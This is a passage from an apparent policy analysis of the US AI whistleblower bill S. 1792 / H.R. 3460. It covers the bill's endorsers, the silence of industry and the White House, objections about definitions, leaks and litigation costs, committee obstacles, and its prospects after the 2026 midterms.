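Members can support the whistleblower bill without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI. Obernolte and Blackburn both sponsor it, but in 2025 Obernolte led the attempt to block state AI laws, according to Bullock and Arnold, and Blackburn forced the vote that defeated it.

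### The campaign outside Congress

Six groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for AI Policy, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition wanted to protect investors as well as safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the bill a "safety valve" that would let regulators hear about national security concerns before they became disasters.

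On 10 June 2025, twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate health committee, urging him to prioritize the bill. All of the original six signed except the Center for AI Policy. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the other signatories included the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Young People's Alliance. No AI developer or technology trade association signed.

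The groups argued that employees, not regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". They mentioned engineers who had exposed models released without proper safeguards and former staff who had revealed data on harm to young people, but named no cases. The only source they cited was the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which is good evidence that some employees felt unable to speak but does not show how many warnings companies have suppressed.

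ARI promoted the letter with a comparison to a fire alarm. MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying that some technology companies "may want to take the battery out of that alarm system". He named no company, so the remark is not evidence that any particular one opposed the bill. ARI has continued to push for whistleblower protections, including by criticizing the July 2026 FRONTIER Act for omitting them.

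The National Whistleblower Center's chairman, Stephen Kohn, called the bill's introduction "a turning point". The center later organized the letter that opposed trading whistleblower protection for preemption. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also supports the bill but wants Congress to rewrite large parts of it. Those two positions could conflict if the bill advances, because most of the initiative's proposals, such as fines based on revenue and protection for disclosures to the press, would give companies new reasons to fight it.

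### Companies and the White House

In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold noted "the lack of any substantial pushback from industry to date" but warned that opponents might still come forward. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or any technology trade association has since taken a public position on S. 1792.

OpenAI says it has corrected the agreements that prompted Grassley's 2024 letter. A company could cite such corrections to argue that Congress need not act. But Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose those terms, and other AI companies can still propose similar ones.

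Bullock and Arnold report that California's SB 53, which also protects AI whistleblowers, drew favorable reactions from some people who usually resist AI regulation, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy commentator Dean Ball. Their reactions suggest that S. 1792 could win similar support. However, SB 53 protects reports about a much narrower set of dangers, so a person could consistently support it and oppose the federal bill.

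Companies may be silent because they have no objection, or because they see no need to oppose a bill that is not advancing. Opposing whistleblower protections would also look bad for a company that says it takes safety seriously. Their response to a scheduled committee vote would be a better test of their views.

Industry's reactions to the larger bills are weak evidence of its views on whistleblower protection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June 2026 that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the Great American AI Act draft, but the whistleblower section was only a small part of it. Trahan's office says that industry stakeholders endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July, but that version contained no protection against retaliation.

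The White House's position on S. 1792 is also unconfirmed. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

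Despite that preference, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. They write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

The administration's informal approach limits what S. 1792 could protect. The bill might not cover an employee who reported that a company had broken a voluntary promise in the accord, or one who reported a breach of internal safety rules, because neither breach necessarily violates federal law.

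### Objections and replies

Because opponents have said so little in public, supporters have raised many of the objections themselves in order to answer them.

Critics could object that the bill's definitions are too broad. The bill covers every employer, and its main threshold, a substantial and specific danger, is not a technical standard. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used this threshold for decades. That is a good answer to the charge that Congress would be inventing a new standard, but rulings on police patrols and body armor are of limited help to a company judging whether a worrying test result counts as a danger.

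Bullock and Arnold point to a private-sector precedent. Federal law protects railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions", so Congress has already accepted that private employees may report a hazard without identifying a broken rule. A hazard on a railroad is usually easier to recognize than one in a model. Still, uncertainty about the definition does an employer little harm unless it wants to punish someone for a report.

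Leaks are a more serious concern. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors without punishment. They consider S. 1792 sensibly limited because it protects only reports made within the company or to officials. Grassley has made a similar point to reassure companies about nondisclosure agreements.

These replies do not fully address the risk of reports to Congress. An employee could send test results to any of 535 members, and the bill sets no rules for how their offices must store them. A member could also read a company's secret into the public record, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley creates the same risk for financial records, but releasing details of a dangerous AI capability could do much more harm. Congress could reduce the risk by directing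 the most sensitive technical material to an agency or committee with secure storage, while still protecting employees who give any member a general warning.

Employers could also object to the cost of litigation, since they face a demanding burden of proof and would usually have to pay their own lawyers even if they won. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill only requires companies not to retaliate. It does not delay products or prescribe safety practices.

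That is true of the statute's direct demands, but an employer with good reason to dismiss someone who has also made a report needs careful records to defend the decision. A leading AI developer can easily afford this, while a start-up with three employees may not have a human resources department. The total burden would probably be small if the bill produced as few cases as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

The bill also overlaps with existing law. An engineer fired for reporting that her company had lied to investors about safety testing might have claims under California law, Sarbanes-Oxley and S. 1792, each with its own deadline. Congress could avoid much of this duplication by protecting only reports of dangers and security weaknesses, but workers with weak state-law protections would then have no new federal claim for reporting lawbreaking.

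A related objection is that audits and government testing could make whistleblowers less necessary. In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold saw little chance that these would become mandatory soon, though the White House's deadline for hiring auditors has weakened that argument. Their stronger argument was that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees a heavily regulated industry and still relies on insiders. The commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is imperfect because those whistleblowers could expect a reward, and S. 1792 offers none.

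### Why the bill has not had a vote

Bullock and Arnold thought S. 1792 "as likely to pass as any AI measure we've seen", because it had bipartisan enthusiasm and faced little opposition, though they added that passing any federal legislation is difficult. Eighteen months later, neither version has a recorded markup. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* page and Modern Action, which tracks the House bill, still listed no action after the committee referrals.

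The bill went to the House and Senate labor committees, which also handle many other subjects. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Committee on Education and the Workforce, according to its *Full Committee* page. Neither he nor Cassidy, his Senate counterpart, is a sponsor, and either can stop the bill by leaving it off his committee's agenda.

Members can bring a bill to the floor without committee approval, but the sponsors have little power to do so. In the House, this takes a petition signed by 218 members, and H.R. 3460 has eight sponsors. The Senate can pass a bill without a committee vote by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

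The sponsors could also try to have a future version sent to the Judiciary Committee, where both Grassley and Coons sit, by writing the AI protections as an addition to the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley. That section is part of the federal criminal code, which the committee handles. The Senate parliamentarian could still decide that the new version was mainly a labor bill.

Larger AI bills have competed for attention. In June 2026, Roll Call said the Great American AI Act draft had joined the "growing ranks" of frameworks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, the same day Cantwell published her framework on catastrophic risk. The three main frontier AI bills followed by early December.

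The whistleblower bill competes with larger bills, some of them from its own sponsors. Obernolte and Lieu put its full text into the American Leadership in AI Act, and Obernolte put a weaker version into his draft with Trahan. Each larger bill gives the protections another route to passage, but also gives committee leaders a reason not to spend time on the smaller bill. Sponsors of a larger bill can then drop the protections while negotiating over something else, as happened with the FRONTIER Act.

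### The effect of the 2026 incidents

The OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face gave Congress an example of a danger that employees might have noticed first. The initial responses focused on government power over models. In July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to act urgently on AI. Obernolte, Lieu and Foushee, who sponsor H.R. 3460, signed the request. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes the signatories as saying that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that others were ready for committees to consider. H.R. 3460 could only be among the bills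 still awaiting committee consideration. The announcement promotes the FRONTIER Act and does not mention whistleblowers.

The incidents therefore seem to have made Congress more willing to regulate AI but not to have advanced the whistleblower bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found the same general willingness in September but cautioned that legislation might not pass quickly. The incidents still give the bill's supporters a useful argument, because the government may need employees to tell it which models are dangerous.

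### The committees in 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. They will hold a 56–44 majority in the Senate, the largest for either party in 16 years, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sanders*. Grassley will therefore lose his chairmanship, while Coons will be in the majority and better placed to press for the bill.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, will probably chair the health committee. *Democrats target RFK Jr. when they take control of Senate* (Skinner, 2026) still described this as expected on 5 December. Cassidy will no longer be the committee's senior Republican. *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt* (Lim, 2026) reported in October that his successor was unclear, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky said in November that he planned to take the position.

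Sanders told reporters that his priority would be "Medicare for All", his plan for universal public health insurance. He hopes to pass it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The whistleblower bill could hardly pass this way, because reconciliation is limited to measures that affect the budget, and the bill would have little effect on it.

News From The States' *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (2026) reports that Sanders also plans to hold oversight investigations and take a "hard look at the impact of AI and robotics" on Americans' well-being. A hearing with AI employees would suit both plans. But he is not a sponsor of S. 1792, and it is unconfirmed whether he intends to take it up. He may be more interested in lost jobs than in safety reports.

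Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, is not a sponsor of H.R. 3460 either. He planned to seek the committee's chairmanship if his party won, according to *A Top Democrat Breaks Down His Party's Plans for K-12* (Klein, 2026).

A Democratic majority could send the bill to the Senate floor without any Republican votes in committee. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would then need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate. Three Republicans have sponsored the bill, so finding a fourth vote does not look difficult, provided those three remain in the Senate and keep supporting it. President Trump could still veto the bill.

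It is unconfirmed whether the sponsors plan to reintroduce the bill in 2027. If they reintroduce it, every cosponsor will have to sign on again, and the sponsors could correct its drafting problems before filing. A corrected bill with Sanders or Scott as a cosponsor would have a much better chance of a committee vote than the current one has had.
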